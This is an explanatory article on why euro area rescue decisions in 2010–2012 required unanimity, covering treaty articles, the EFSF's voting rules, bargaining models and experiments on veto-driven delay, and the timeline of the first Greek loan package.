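# Unanimity and consensus rules in euro area crisis management, 2010–2012

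## Who had to agree before the euro area could act?

The euro area is the group of European Union countries that use the euro. It had 16 members in 2010 and 17 from January 2011, when Estonia joined, out of 27 EU countries. In the autumn of 2009 a new Greek government disclosed that the country's public finances were far worse than its predecessor had reported. Over the next three years investors lost confidence in the debt of Greece, Ireland and Portugal, and later Spain and Italy. The other members responded first with loans and then by setting up funds to make loans. Almost every step required unanimity, which meant that a single member could block it.

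### One currency, sixteen treasuries

Euro area countries share a currency and a central bank, the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets one interest rate for all of them. In 2010 they had no common treasury, and their sixteen governments taxed, spent and borrowed separately. When Nevada's economy collapses, the US federal government keeps paying pensions there and backing the banks, with money it raises from the whole country. No euro area institution had that role. The EU's own budget, at about 1% of the Union's output, was far too small to support a member through a crisis.

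A government that spends more than it collects in taxes borrows the difference, mostly by selling bonds. A bond is a promise to pay fixed interest each year and repay the sum borrowed on a set date. The buyer can resell it, and its price changes from day to day. An investor who pays €100 for a bond that will pay out €105 in one year, when it ends, earns 5%. If holders become nervous and the price falls to €97, the next buyer earns a little over 8%. This annual return at the market price is the yield, and it is roughly the interest rate the government would have to pay on new borrowing.

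A country's spread is the gap between its bond yield and Germany's, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At the end of March 2010, Greece sold €5 billion of seven-year bonds at a yield of 5.9%, a spread of 325 basis points, according to the legal scholar Vestert Borger's *The transformation of the euro* (2018). Greece would therefore pay about €160 million a year more in interest than Germany would have paid on the same amount. In early April the yield on ten-year Greek bonds reached 7.5%, the highest since Greece adopted the euro in 2001.

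Governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones, so a high yield raises their interest costs gradually, as each old bond falls due, until they can no longer afford the yield that buyers demand.

A country with its own currency has a way out at that point. The British government borrows in pounds, which the Bank of England can create, so holders of British bonds may worry that inflation will erode what they receive, but they need not worry much about not being paid. By adopting the euro, Greece had given up this option, and in effect it owed its debts in a currency it could not create. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the founding treaty that governs the euro, only the ECB may authorise the issue of euro banknotes (Article 128), and neither the ECB nor any national central bank may take instructions from a government (Article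 130).

### Three articles of the treaty

The euro's founders foresaw that a government in trouble would look for help from the central bank or from its neighbours, and they tried to rule out both.

Article 123 bars the ECB and national central banks from giving governments overdrafts or any other credit, and from buying bonds directly from them. The word "directly" leaves room to buy the same bonds from investors who already hold them, as the ECB began to do in May 2010.

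Under Article 125, the no-bailout clause, neither the EU nor any member state may "be liable for or assume the commitments" of another member's government. The idea was that investors would charge a careless government higher interest if they knew nobody else would pay its debts, and that the higher cost would discipline it.

In 2010 nobody could be sure whether a loan counted as assuming the borrower's commitments. Otmar Issing, a former member of the ECB's Executive Board, wrote that February that any aid amounting to a bailout, even indirectly, would break the treaties. A month later José Manuel Barroso, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, took the opposite view, saying that "no-bailout does not mean no help" (quoted in Borger).

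The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter only in November 2012, in a case brought by the Irish parliamentarian Thomas Pringle. The judgment, published by BAILII, agreed with Barroso's reading on three grounds. First, the words "be liable for" and "assume" in Article 125, the no-bailout clause, do not cover every form of assistance. Second, the treaty elsewhere lets the EU assist a member in difficulty, and does not describe that power as an exception to the clause. Third, Article 123 bans "any other type of credit facility", stricter wording that the drafters could have repeated in Article 125 if they had wanted to ban all lending.

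The judges attached three conditions to such loans: the borrowing country must remain responsible for its own debts, the terms must push it towards sound budgets, and the loan must be indispensable to the stability of the euro area as a whole. These conditions closely match what the governments had been doing. But the governments had been lending for two and a half years without the ruling, and the more cautious among them, Germany above all, had designed each rescue to look as little like a bailout as possible.

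Article 122 allows the Council, where ministers of all EU governments vote, to grant EU money to a member in difficulty because of "natural disasters or exceptional occurrences beyond its control". Years of overspending do not fit that wording well, but this was the only provision under which the EU itself could lend to a euro country. The Council could use it by qualified majority, a threshold above one half that is often weighted by population or capital share.

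### Who decided what

Several bodies therefore had a part in any rescue, and they worked under very different rules.

| Matter | Who decided in 2010 | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Political line of the euro area | Euro summit (16 leaders) and Eurogroup (16 finance ministers) | Consensus |
| Rescue loans and funds between governments | The governments lending or guaranteeing the money | Unanimity |
| Change to the EU treaties | All 27 governments, then each country by its own procedure | Unanimity plus ratification |
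| Ordinary EU law, and aid under Article 122 | Ministers of all 27 countries in the Council | Qualified majority |
| Monetary policy | ECB Governing Council (22 members) | Simple majority, one vote each |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans | IMF Executive Board (24 directors) | Majority of votes, weighted by each country's financial stake |

Consensus means deciding without a vote once nobody objects, whether or not the law requires it. In 2010, the euro summit, a meeting of the euro area's heads of state or government, and the Eurogroup, the regular meeting of its finance ministers, were both still informal gatherings. Neither had money of its own. A summit could announce that the euro area would act, and investors took such announcements seriously, but the money had to come from national budgets.

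When the Council decided by qualified majority in 2010, each country had a fixed number of votes, from 3 for Malta to 29 for each of the four largest countries. A proposal needed 255 of the 345 votes to pass, so blocking one took 91 votes, more than any government had alone.

The ECB's Governing Council consists of the six members of its Executive Board and the governors of the national central banks, 22 people in 2010. Under EUR-Lex's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), it decides by simple majority, and its president has the casting vote in a tie. Twelve votes were enough, and the Maltese governor's vote counted as much as that of the president of Germany's Bundesbank. Votes on a few matters, such as the ECB's capital, are instead weighted by each national central bank's share of that capital, and adopting a new method of monetary control requires two-thirds of the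 votes cast.

The ECB rarely counts votes. According to its own explanation of its voting system, it makes most decisions by consensus, so an ordinary meeting of its Governing Council might have looked much like a meeting of the Eurogroup. But a finance minister who disagreed with the rest of the Eurogroup about a loan could block it, while a governor who disagreed with the rest of the Governing Council could argue and delay a decision a little but not stop it.

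The IMF, which lends to countries in payment difficulties, also gave no country a veto over ordinary loans. Each country's votes there depend mainly on its quota, the sum it has subscribed. Greece was promised €110 billion in May 2010, €30 billion from the IMF and €80 billion from euro area governments.

### Why the money came by contract

The euro area could in principle have sent its rescue money through the EU under Article 122, by qualified majority, and the Commission proposed to send much of it that way. On Sunday 9 May 2010, a week after ministers had agreed the Greek loans, it put forward a regulation for a larger scheme open to any euro country in distress. The EU would borrow against its budget and lend out the proceeds. The budget had room for only about €60 billion, so the Commission wanted the euro area states to guarantee any EU lending above that amount.

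Borger describes two objections to the proposal. One came from Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, who told his colleagues that he could not accept a large scheme under Article 122 because the other countries could outvote Britain and draw it into rescuing a currency it did not use. The Commission had tried to address this concern by limiting the guarantees to euro members.

The German objection was harder to overcome. Thomas de Maizière, standing in for a finance minister who had fallen ill on arrival in Brussels, said that his government could not accept a large aid scheme under EU law. Chancellor Angela Merkel feared that Germany's constitutional court would strike it down. The court had approved German membership of the euro in the 1990s on the understanding that the currency union would be a community of stability. A group of professors had already announced in the press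 that they would sue if Germany helped Greece in breach of the no-bailout clause. Merkel wanted national finance ministers and parliaments to control most of the money. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France wanted the Commission to run the mechanism, so that leaders would not need a parliamentary vote at home.

Borger, who is not arguing Germany's case, also thinks the Commission's plan was legally doubtful. Article 122 permits the EU to give assistance but does not mention making member states contribute to it. Article 143 does, but it applies only to countries outside the euro. The Court of Justice reached a related conclusion in *Pringle*. It found that the treaties gave the EU no specific power to set up a permanent rescue fund for euro members, so those members were free to create one by agreement among themselves. The judges mentioned Article 352, a general clause for cases in which the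 treaties supply no power, as another possible basis, and observed that the EU had not used it. Using it would not have removed the veto, because Article 352 requires unanimity among all 27 governments.

The ministers put €60 billion into the EU scheme, which ran on qualified majority, and €440 billion, 88% of the European total, into an arrangement outside EU law. Germany had wanted each country to lend separately, but other ministers did not want to add to their public debt or go back to their parliaments so soon after the Greek vote. Early on Monday, a Dutch official, Maarten Verwey, broke the deadlock by suggesting a company that would borrow on the markets against the governments' guarantees. This became the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), a public limited company registered in Luxembourg, whose main agreement with its shareholder governments fell under English law.

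Once the governments acted outside EU law, some degree of unanimity was unavoidable, because a contract binds only those who sign it and no majority of states can oblige another state to lend. Later decisions did not all have to be unanimous, since shareholders can agree at the outset to accept majority votes, and the EFSF's shareholders did so on some matters. Under the Irish Statute Book's *EFSF Framework Agreement*, states holding two-thirds of the guarantees could decide on individual bond sales and on whether to waive or restructure an existing loan. The larger steps required unanimity, including granting a loan, approving its conditions, paying out each instalment, raising the total of guarantees and changing the agreement itself.

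The states that expected to pay had insisted on a veto over each loan from the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF). The official history published by the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which succeeded the EFSF as the permanent rescue fund in October 2012, describes the veto as the EFSF's chief drawback for countries in distress. For the richer countries that would underwrite the loans, however, the fund was "unthinkable without this veto power." The treaty basis explains why the governments had to act by agreement among themselves, but it did not require a veto over each loan. If the contractual form had itself dictated unanimity, the governments could not have founded the ESM with an emergency procedure that needs only 85% of the votes.

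### Legal vetoes and practical ones

Even where the EFSF agreement required unanimity, only the guarantors present and voting had to agree. A government that disliked a loan but did not want to be seen blocking it could therefore abstain or stay away. Greece had no vote on new loans because, as a borrower, it no longer issued guarantees.

The lenders also made sure that one slow country could not delay the start of the loans. The Irish Statute Book's *Intercreditor Agreement* (2010), the contract of 8 May among the 15 governments lending to Greece, took effect once five of them, together providing at least two-thirds of the money, had confirmed that their national procedures were complete. If a lender was not ready for a payment, the others would cover its share, up to the limit each had promised. But each instalment after the first required a unanimous decision that Greece had kept to its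 conditions.

Ireland could sign the Greek loan agreements without contributing to the first instalment. That instalment went to Greece on 18 May, the day the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, presented the necessary bill to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2010). Ireland was to contribute to later instalments once its legislation had passed.

National parliaments had no seat in the Eurogroup and no vote in the EFSF. Their power came from domestic law, which in many countries barred the government from lending or guaranteeing money without their approval. How much power this gave a parliament depended on how much money its country was contributing. In August 2010, Slovakia's parliament refused to contribute €816 million to the Greek loans. Slovakia was the poorest member of the euro area, poorer than Greece, and its voters had just elected a government critical of the rescue. Olli Rehn, the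 European commissioner responsible for the euro, called the refusal a breach of solidarity, but Slovakia's share was about 1% of the package, and the payments to Greece went on without it.

Slovakia's share of the EFSF guarantees was small, around €4.4 billion out of €440 billion. Under the agreement, the obligation to issue guarantees took effect once states with 90% of the total had confirmed. Slovakia alone therefore could not have stopped the fund from opening, but Germany, France, Italy or Spain could have, since each held more than 10%. Germany also had more influence than its share alone gave it. When de Maizière suggested on 9 May that the other states set up a common fund while Germany lent separately, they rejected the idea because investors would not have trusted a fund without Germany's backing.

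A refusal by the Bundestag, the German parliament, could have ended a rescue that Slovakia's refusal only slightly reduced, although both governments had the same legal veto over each new EFSF loan. A parliament could also in effect direct its country's legal veto if domestic law required ministers to get its consent before voting in the fund, as German law began to do in 2011.

Courts also had a veto in practice. They could not refuse a loan in advance, but if a court ruled that a government had broken its constitution or the EU treaties, that government might have had to withdraw from commitments on which the others relied. Claimants challenged the rescue funds in Germany, Estonia and Ireland, and all of them lost. The Irish case, Pringle, was not decided until November 2012, weeks after the permanent fund had opened.

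## Why would a unanimity rule slow a decision that everyone needs?

Every euro area government stood to lose if the currency broke up. But even if all of them preferred a rescue to no rescue, they could still disagree about who should pay and on what terms, and each could use its veto to hold out for a better deal. In models and laboratory experiments, economists have found that unanimity often causes delay, and that the delay is sometimes worthwhile.

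### The price of protection

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in a chapter called *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group before he knows which questions will come up or which side he will be on. He expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm he suffers when others decide against his interests. Decision costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement and the value of good bargains the group never strikes.

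External costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree. At one extreme, any single member can act for everyone. In the chapter's example, anybody in a town may order repairs to his own street at the taxpayers' expense, so the town spends far too much on roads. Under unanimity, external costs are zero because nobody consents to being harmed.

Reaching a decision takes more time and effort as the rule requires more members to agree, and the increase is steepest near unanimity. When a group needs only some of its members, a member who asks for too much gets nothing, because the others can turn to someone else. When it needs all of them, any member can withhold consent and try to obtain concessions worth the full value of the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock thought that bargaining costs "might approach infinity" in groups of substantial size, but that was too strong, since the euro area's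 governments repeatedly reached unanimous agreement.

A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, illustrates the difference with planning rules. In some American towns the owners of 20% of the nearby property could block a change in how a plot was used, so a developer needed consent from the owners of the other 80%. Getting 80% is much easier than getting 100%, partly because it takes fewer signatures, but also because an owner who holds out for a large payment under the 80% rule may find that the developer has settled with his neighbours and no longer needs him.

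On this account, the best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. They also thought that something close to unanimity could be worth the effort where a decision might severely harm a member, for instance by taking away property. A rescue loan comes fairly close to that case, because a government that lost the vote would have had to lend billions that it might never get back, as Alistair Darling had feared for Britain.

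### Seventeen approvals by a date

Some of the delay under unanimity would occur even without bargaining. If each of 17 governments independently has a 95% chance of approving a measure by a certain date, the probability that all 17 approve in time is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. If 16 approvals are enough, the measure also passes when exactly one government misses the date. This adds 17 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁶, or about 37 percentage points, for a total of 79%. If 15 are enough, the probability is 95%. Unanimity would be that likely only if each government had a 99.7% chance of approving in time.

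The calculation unrealistically assumes that the governments acted independently. All 17 read the same news and worried about the same bond markets, so a panic would have made them all hurry. This makes unanimity more likely than the calculation suggests. If all 17 always acted alike, the chance that they would all be on time would be 95%, the same as for any one of them. Their individual chances also differed. A government with a secure majority and a simple procedure might have been almost certain to approve, while one with a quarrelling coalition, like Slovakia's in October 2011, might have had about an even chance.

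Drafters can also weaken a proposal while governments consider it, until the most reluctant member lets it through. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model consensus decisions in this way and find that the member least willing to accept a proposal limits what that proposal can require of any member, however many or few are opposed. A group could therefore approve every proposal on time but, because of the unanimity rule, adopt weaker measures than most of its members wanted.

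### Why tough demands survive

The calculation treats each government's approval as a matter of chance. A government can also withhold approval on purpose to get better terms, and this works better if it can convince the others that it cannot give way. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, described the tactic in 1956. A negotiator can make public promises that would be humiliating to break, or arrive with a mandate that forbids concessions.

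Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, built this tactic into a model of a group dividing a fixed sum, or pie. Each round of the game has four steps:

1. Every player announces the smallest share he will accept.
2. Each announcement becomes binding with probability ρ, independently of the others. A player whose announcement fails has a "loophole" and is free to accept less. Everyone can see whose announcements are binding.
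3. A random draw picks one player, who proposes a division of the pie.
4. The players vote. If enough of them accept, the game ends. If not, a new round begins with fresh announcements, and the players value the pie less because they have had to wait.

A loophole is anything that gives a government an excuse to back down. New information can provide that excuse by undermining the reasons the government gave for its position, and a crash in the bond market presumably could too.

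Suppose three players must agree unanimously on how to divide a pie of 100. Each announces a demand that has a 50% chance of being binding, and each round of delay reduces the value of the pie by 10%. In one equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only his own behaviour, all three demand a little over 45. A player whose demand isn't binding will accept a little over 27, which is what he can expect if he refuses and waits for the next round. If only one demand is binding, the group can meet it, because about 45 for that player and about 27 for each of the others uses up the pie. If two demands are binding, the players need at least 118, so they reach no deal and lose a round.

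None of the three can do better by changing her demand of 45. If one of them lowers hers to 40, and her demand and one other are binding, the three need 40, 45 and 27. That adds up to 112, more than the 100 available. To make a deal possible in that case, she would have to drop to 27, which she can already expect by waiting. Any smaller concession gives money away without making agreement more likely. If she asks for more than 45, the others would rather wait, even when both have loopholes. So all three keep demanding 45, and they fail to agree in half of all rounds. Each can expect about 30 from the game, compared with 33 from an immediate equal split.

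Miettinen and Vanberg prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists under unanimity. It does more damage when players can bind themselves more firmly. With three players, the chance of agreement in any one round is (1 − ρ)²(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the probability that an announcement binds. If announcements bind only 10% of the time, that chance is 97%, and they hardly matter. If they bind 90% of the time, it is under 3%, and waiting destroys more than three-quarters of the pie's value. More players also make agreement harder, because all but one must have loopholes before there can be a deal. With 17 players and announcements that bind half the time, that happens in about one round in 7,300. This is the model's worst case and not a forecast for the euro area, whose ministers agreed on a €500 billion package in one night.

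A better, more modest equilibrium sometimes exists alongside the tough one. If all three players demand exactly a third, they can agree at once even when every demand is binding. But a player with a loophole will accept 30, which leaves 3.3 that would normally go to the proposer, and a rival can try to capture it by raising his own demand from 33.3 to 36.7. If announcements bind half the time, then in the rounds where his own demand holds, he gains in half of the cases and loses in a quarter, so he raises his demand and the modest equilibrium fails. It survives only if announcements bind at least 63% of the time. For n players the threshold is ((n − 1)/(2n − 1)) raised to the power 1/(n − 1). It comes to about 96% for 17 players, because in a group that large somebody nearly always has a loophole to exploit.

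If two votes out of three are enough, the proposer needs only one partner and will choose whichever of the other two demands less. If everyone demands 60, each of those two has an even chance of being chosen, and either can make sure of it by asking for 59. The other then has a reason to ask for 58. The undercutting stops when nobody demands more than 30, the value of waiting, and the first proposal passes. Miettinen and Vanberg show that this holds for a group of any size and for any rule short of unanimity. In their model, 17 governments could eliminate the delay by requiring 16 votes.

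Giving up unanimity would have had a drawback for governments. In the three-player game under majority rule, the proposer keeps 70, pays one partner 30 and gives the third player nothing. The players do equally well on average because each is equally likely to be the proposer, but every deal leaves one of them out. The excluded player in the model can do no worse than get nothing, whereas a government outvoted on a rescue fund could have been made to pay for a deal it opposed. Miettinen and Vanberg deliberately left out this kind of harm to isolate the losses from delay, and they say it could be a reason to keep unanimity.

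Several other simplifications matter for the euro area. All players are equally important, whereas in practice Germany was indispensable and Malta was not. Nobody has private information, and delay is always a waste. The players never deal with each other again after dividing the pie, whereas finance ministers would meet again the following month. Van Elteren and Kleshnina point out that a member may let through a proposal it dislikes because a veto would put later cooperation at risk. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two players for whom each agreement becomes the starting point of the next negotiation. If they are patient and lose little by making commitments, they can avoid nearly all the waste, because a player who took everything today could expect mostly conflict afterwards.

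Miettinen and Vanberg also suggest that more frequent meetings would help, since a loophole is less likely to appear in a short interval and there is less to gain by betting on one. But as the gap between rounds shrinks to nothing, the modest equilibrium always becomes possible while the tough one remains possible too, and in the tough one the players can wait almost indefinitely. As real-world support, they mention that the World Trade Organization and the EU both had more trouble deciding after admitting new members. That fits the model, but new members also brought new disagreements, which would have slowed decisions under any rule.

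### Three students and £20

Without the announcements, the theory predicts no delay under either rule, because a sensible proposer offers the others just enough to accept. Miller and Vanberg tested this simpler game on 48 students at Oxford in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. Groups of three divided £20, and the amount shrank by 10% after each round without agreement. Half the students needed a majority to pass a proposal, and half needed unanimity. They played 15 games, with new partners each time, and were paid for one game. In each round, all three members wrote a proposal and voted on all three, and the computer then picked one proposal to count.

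Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. The difference is just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.04), and the test probably overstates its significance because it treats repeated votes by the same students as if they came from different people.

Some difference would have appeared even if the students had been equally agreeable under both rules, because three yes votes are harder to get than two. Miller and Vanberg also tested whether the rule changed how people voted. They found that students were less accommodating under unanimity, but only when offers were poor. The opposite was possible, since anyone who votes no under unanimity knows that he has blocked the deal. In theory, waiting was worth about 30% of the pie. Students rejected offers at that level 48% of the time under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. They rejected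 almost all lower offers (92% and 100%) and accepted about 90% of higher offers under both rules.

The likely explanation resembles the one in the commitment model. A student who refuses a mediocre offer may be left out of the next one under majority rule but can't be under unanimity, so refusing is safer. However, students gained little by it. In the 22 cases where a student voted no under unanimity and the proposal counted, the rejected offer averaged 28% of £20, or £5.60, and the same students were then offered an average of 32% of the remaining £18, or £5.76. They gained about 16 pence each, while their group lost £2. With so few cases this is only a hint, but it shows how refusing can be sensible for each person and still leave the group poorer.

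The experiment measured refusals better than long delays because, by chance, only 13% of the groups went on to a second round. The students also couldn't talk, threaten or make promises. In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) instead let players make and accept offers whenever they liked, and agreement still took longer under unanimity.

The evidence fits the theory least well on group size. Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimity to require especially great time and effort in large groups, and the commitment model implies the same. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) compared groups of three with groups of seven and found that proposals failed more often in the larger groups under both rules. Unanimity was slower at both sizes, but its disadvantage did not grow with group size. This result does not show what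 happens with 17 governments, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the model's more dramatic numbers.

### When a refusal helps the group

In the same experiments, unanimity protected students from being left out. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three-quarters of the proposals gave one of the three students nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each student at least 30%.

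Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found a similar pattern when copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, negotiated on behalf of three groups. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and all 15 left at least one group worse off than no deal. Only two offers passed under unanimity, and both benefited all three groups. Every game had one possible compromise that was good for all three groups, but under unanimity the proposer offered it in only 2 of 24 games. In most games, therefore, the chance of agreement was lost before anyone cast a veto. The same could happen among ministers, and people reading a record of the vote would blame the minister who said no.

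There is also a practical argument for unanimity among states. If no court or police force can make an outvoted state pay, a majority decision works only as far as the minority is willing to respect it. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, whose work van Elteren and Kleshnina summarise, showed that unanimity may then be the only rule that members will obey.

The explanations above treat delay as a drawback that comes with protection. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, studied a case in which delay benefits the group. Three players have $24 to divide. If they don't agree, there is a 20% chance that the game ends and they all get nothing. Otherwise, the next round's budget is either $24 again or $48, with equal probability. A group that always holds out for the $48 gets $32 on average, even allowing for the risk of ending up with nothing, so it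 should wait rather than divide the $24.

In theory, a unanimity rule leads to delay. Waiting is worth a third of $32, about $10.67, to each player, and $24 is not enough to give all three that much. Under majority rule, a proposer needs only one other player's agreement. A player who expects the group to split every later budget at once, and who might be left out, values waiting at just $9.60. The proposer can offer that player $9.60, keep $14.40 and give the third nothing, and the two settle early because each fears being left out later.

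The experiment involved 288 students in San Diego, who could chat before each proposal. In one version the large budget was $96, and groups should in theory wait under both rules. In another, the budget always stayed at $24.

| Large budget | Groups that put off dividing $24: majority | Groups that put off dividing $24: unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| $48 | 54% (theory: 0%) | 80% (theory: 100%) |
| $96 | 73% (theory: 100%) | 95% (theory: 100%) |

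Unanimity did better in both versions, though majority groups were more patient with the $48 budget than the theory predicts. Agranov and colleagues attribute this patience to proposers sharing more equally than predicted, which gave players less reason to fear exclusion. With that budget, proposers were about equally likely under the two rules to skip a round without making an offer. The difference came from the voters, who rejected 7% of the proposals to divide $24 under majority rule and 58% under unanimity. A single vote blocked almost half of the proposals rejected under unanimity.

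When the budget could not grow, the students rejected 8% of proposals under majority rule and 26% under unanimity, much as in Oxford. They were more willing to vote no under unanimity in every version of the game. This willingness cost them money when the budget was shrinking but earned them money when it was likely to grow.

Governments disagreed about which of these games the euro area was playing. A minister who believed that a few more weeks would bring better figures from Athens or stricter conditions would have thought the pie was growing, while one watching bond yields rise would have thought it was shrinking. A government can also have reasons to wait that don't benefit the group, such as Germany's regional election in May 2010.

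### What happens if nobody agrees

Failing to agree costs £2 in the Oxford game, whereas in San Diego players can gain from it. The default outcome is what happens when no decision is made, and how harmful a veto is depends on it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf made this point central to the study of European institutions, crediting it to Elinor Ostrom. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) argued that economists who praised unanimity had implicitly assumed a harmless default, in which people who fail to agree carry on separately. This is true when states are deciding whether to set up a common policy. Once the policy exists, the default is that it continues, and a single government that likes it can keep it going after it has stopped making sense.

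His main European example was the common agricultural policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices and produced expensive surpluses. Germany and Britain paid in more than they received and wanted to limit the cost, but the subsidies continued unless every government agreed to a reform. They made some progress in 1984, when the European Community was running out of money. Raising its revenue also required unanimity, but this time failure to agree would have left the budget empty, hurting the governments that wanted the subsidies to continue.

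The harm a unanimity rule does depends on what happens if the governments miss the date. In the example of the 17 governments, requiring all of them to agree instead of 16 raised the chance of missing it by about 37 percentage points. As a rough calculation, if missing the date costs the group €10 billion, the stricter rule costs €3.7 billion on average. If missing it does little harm, so does the rule. A failure to agree on enlarging the EFSF left the existing fund in place, which was tolerable in a calm month, but a failure to approve a loan instalment could leave a government unable to repay a bond that week.

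If the outcome without a deal is bad, delay is more harmful, but members also have a reason to agree. They may agree quickly if that outcome is equally bad for all of them. Agreement is harder when it is much worse for some than for others, because the member with the least to fear can wait longest and the others have to offer it better terms. In a debt crisis, that member is likely to be a rich lender whose own bonds investors still trust, and it will usually be putting up most of the money.

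Records of decisions under the Antarctic Treaty, where any state with a vote can block a measure, suggest that new arrangements are harder to agree on than revisions. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 papers that states had submitted to the treaty's meetings since 1991. The meetings immediately adopted 80% of the proposals to revise an existing arrangement, but only 38% of the proposals for something new. Revisions may simply be less controversial, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the rule. In 2010 the euro area faced the harder task of creating something new. It had no rescue fund to revise, and would still have none if its members failed to agree.

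Scharpf also warned that states bound together could give up the means to act on their own and then fail to agree on a common solution. Greece had no currency of its own, so it could only ask the other members for a loan, and it needed an answer before its bonds matured.

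## How did the first Greek rescue take from February to May 2010?

Greece had large debts falling due on 19 May 2010, and by late April it could no longer afford to borrow the money from investors. The other euro area governments first promised to act on 11 February and paid out their first loan on 18 May, one day before the deadline. On 10 May, after a single weekend of talks, they also agreed on a much larger fund for the rest of the euro area.

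The sums in this table include the IMF's expected share.

| Date in 2010 | Decision | Money on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Leaders promise to act "if needed" | No sum |
| 25 March | Leaders agree on loans as a last resort | No sum |
| 11 April | Finance ministers set the loan terms | €40–45 billion for one year |
| 2 May | Finance ministers activate the loans | €110 billion over three years |
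| 10 May | Finance ministers agree on a fund for other members | €750 billion |

### A promise without a sum

Greece's outgoing government had forecast a 2009 deficit, the gap between its spending and revenue, of 3.7% of economic output. In October 2009, George Papandreou's new government raised the figure to 12.5%, about four times the EU's limit. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put it at 13.6% in April 2010 and 15.4% that November. Greek output was about €240 billion a year, according to Trading Economics' *Euro Zone Nations Offer 30 Billion Euros to Greece*, so the deficit estimate had risen from about €9 billion to about €37 billion.

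Greece's spread over Germany widened from 138 basis points in early October 2009 to 238 at the end of December, when its ten-year yield was 5.49%, according to *Safeguarding the Euro in Times of Crisis*, the official history of the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund. The book also reports that when the Greek finance minister, George Papaconstantinou, met his German counterpart, Wolfgang Schäuble, in late 2009, Schäuble told him that there was "no Plan B" and that Greece would have to cope alone. Christine Lagarde, the French finance minister, took a similar position but said that events might change her mind. In January, Papandreou and Papaconstantinou met the head of the IMF in a kitchen at the Davos conference, to avoid attention, and discussed how much money Greece might need.

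Commission officials had begun planning a rescue in December, well before the governments agreed to lend anything. Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary, thought the sums under discussion were too small. He argued that a fund only just large enough could speed up a run on Greek bonds, because investors who doubted that it was sufficient would keep selling.

The leaders of all 27 EU countries met in Brussels on 11 February. In the European Council's *Statement by the Heads of State or Government of the European Union* (2010), they called on Greece to cut its deficit by four percentage points that year and said euro area members would take "determined and coordinated action, if needed". They did not specify the amount or form of any help, or the conditions under which they would provide it. They also noted that Greece had not requested support, though no aid was yet on offer. The Washington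 Times (2010) reported that investors were disappointed because they had hoped for something more concrete.

For the next few weeks the other governments waited for Greece to act. Their finance ministers set Greece deficit targets of 8.7% of output for 2010 and less than 3% for 2012. On 5 March the Greek parliament froze pensions, cut civil servants' pay and raised taxes. The ministers welcomed this and asked for the rest of the promised reforms.

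### Loans as a last resort

France and Germany brokered a rescue plan, and the other leaders approved it on 25 March after "months of fractious debate" (Castle and Saltmarsh, *Europeans Reach Deal on Rescue Plan for Greece*, 2010). Each euro area country would lend to Greece directly, in proportion to its share of the ECB's capital, and the IMF would lend alongside them. Greece would pay an unsubsidised interest rate. Each payment would require a unanimous decision, based on an assessment by the Commission and the ECB.

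The leaders described the loans as a last resort, "meaning in particular that market financing is insufficient", according to the text printed by the financial news site ForexLive. Under this condition, the governments could lend only after Greece had lost access to the bond market, not earlier to keep it there. Germany, the strongest opponent of a European scheme, could veto the loans if it thought Greece still had access.

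Again the leaders named no sum. The World Socialist Web Site (2010) reported press estimates of €22 billion to €30 billion, with about two-thirds coming from the euro area. The leaders also left the interest rate open and stressed that they had not activated the loans. A group of finance ministry officials under Maarten Verwey, who would propose the EFSF six weeks later, worked on how to pool 15 separate national loans.

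Greece's ten-year yield rose to 7.5% in early April, and on Friday 9 April the rating agency Fitch cut Greece to the lowest grade above "junk".

### A price, and enough money for 2010

Two days after the downgrade, the finance ministers agreed on loan terms by conference call. The euro area would lend up to €30 billion in the first year, and the IMF would add between €10 billion and €15 billion.

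The interest rate was based on the three-month rate at which euro area banks lent to one another, or its fixed-rate equivalent. The ministers added three percentage points, a fourth for money still outstanding after three years, and a one-off fee of up to half a point. The Eurogroup's *Statement on the support to Greece by Euro area Members States* gives the example of a three-year loan, which would have cost Greece about 5%. Investors had been asking for about 7.5% the week before, according to domain-b's *Euro zone offers Greece €30 billion in emergency loans* (2010). On €30 billion, the lower rate would have saved Greece about €750 million a year. Even so, Greece would have paid at least three points more than financially stable governments did, and the official history calls the charges counterproductive. The lenders later reduced them several times.

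The offer looked sufficient for 2010. ForexLive's *Greece Welcomes Move, Says Still Expects To Fund Needs Via The Markets* (2010) reported that Greece expected to borrow €54 billion that year and had already raised €22 billion. That left €32 billion to find, less than the €40–45 billion on offer. But the ministers had put off any decision about the second and third years, so an investor holding a Greek bond that matured in 2012 still did not know whether the other governments would help Greece repay it.

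It was also unclear who would decide when to activate the loans. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Eurogroup's president, said it was up to the Greek government, in remarks published by the Luxembourg government (2010). Under the terms he was announcing, however, the lenders would decide. Papaconstantinou said Greece still hoped to borrow from investors.

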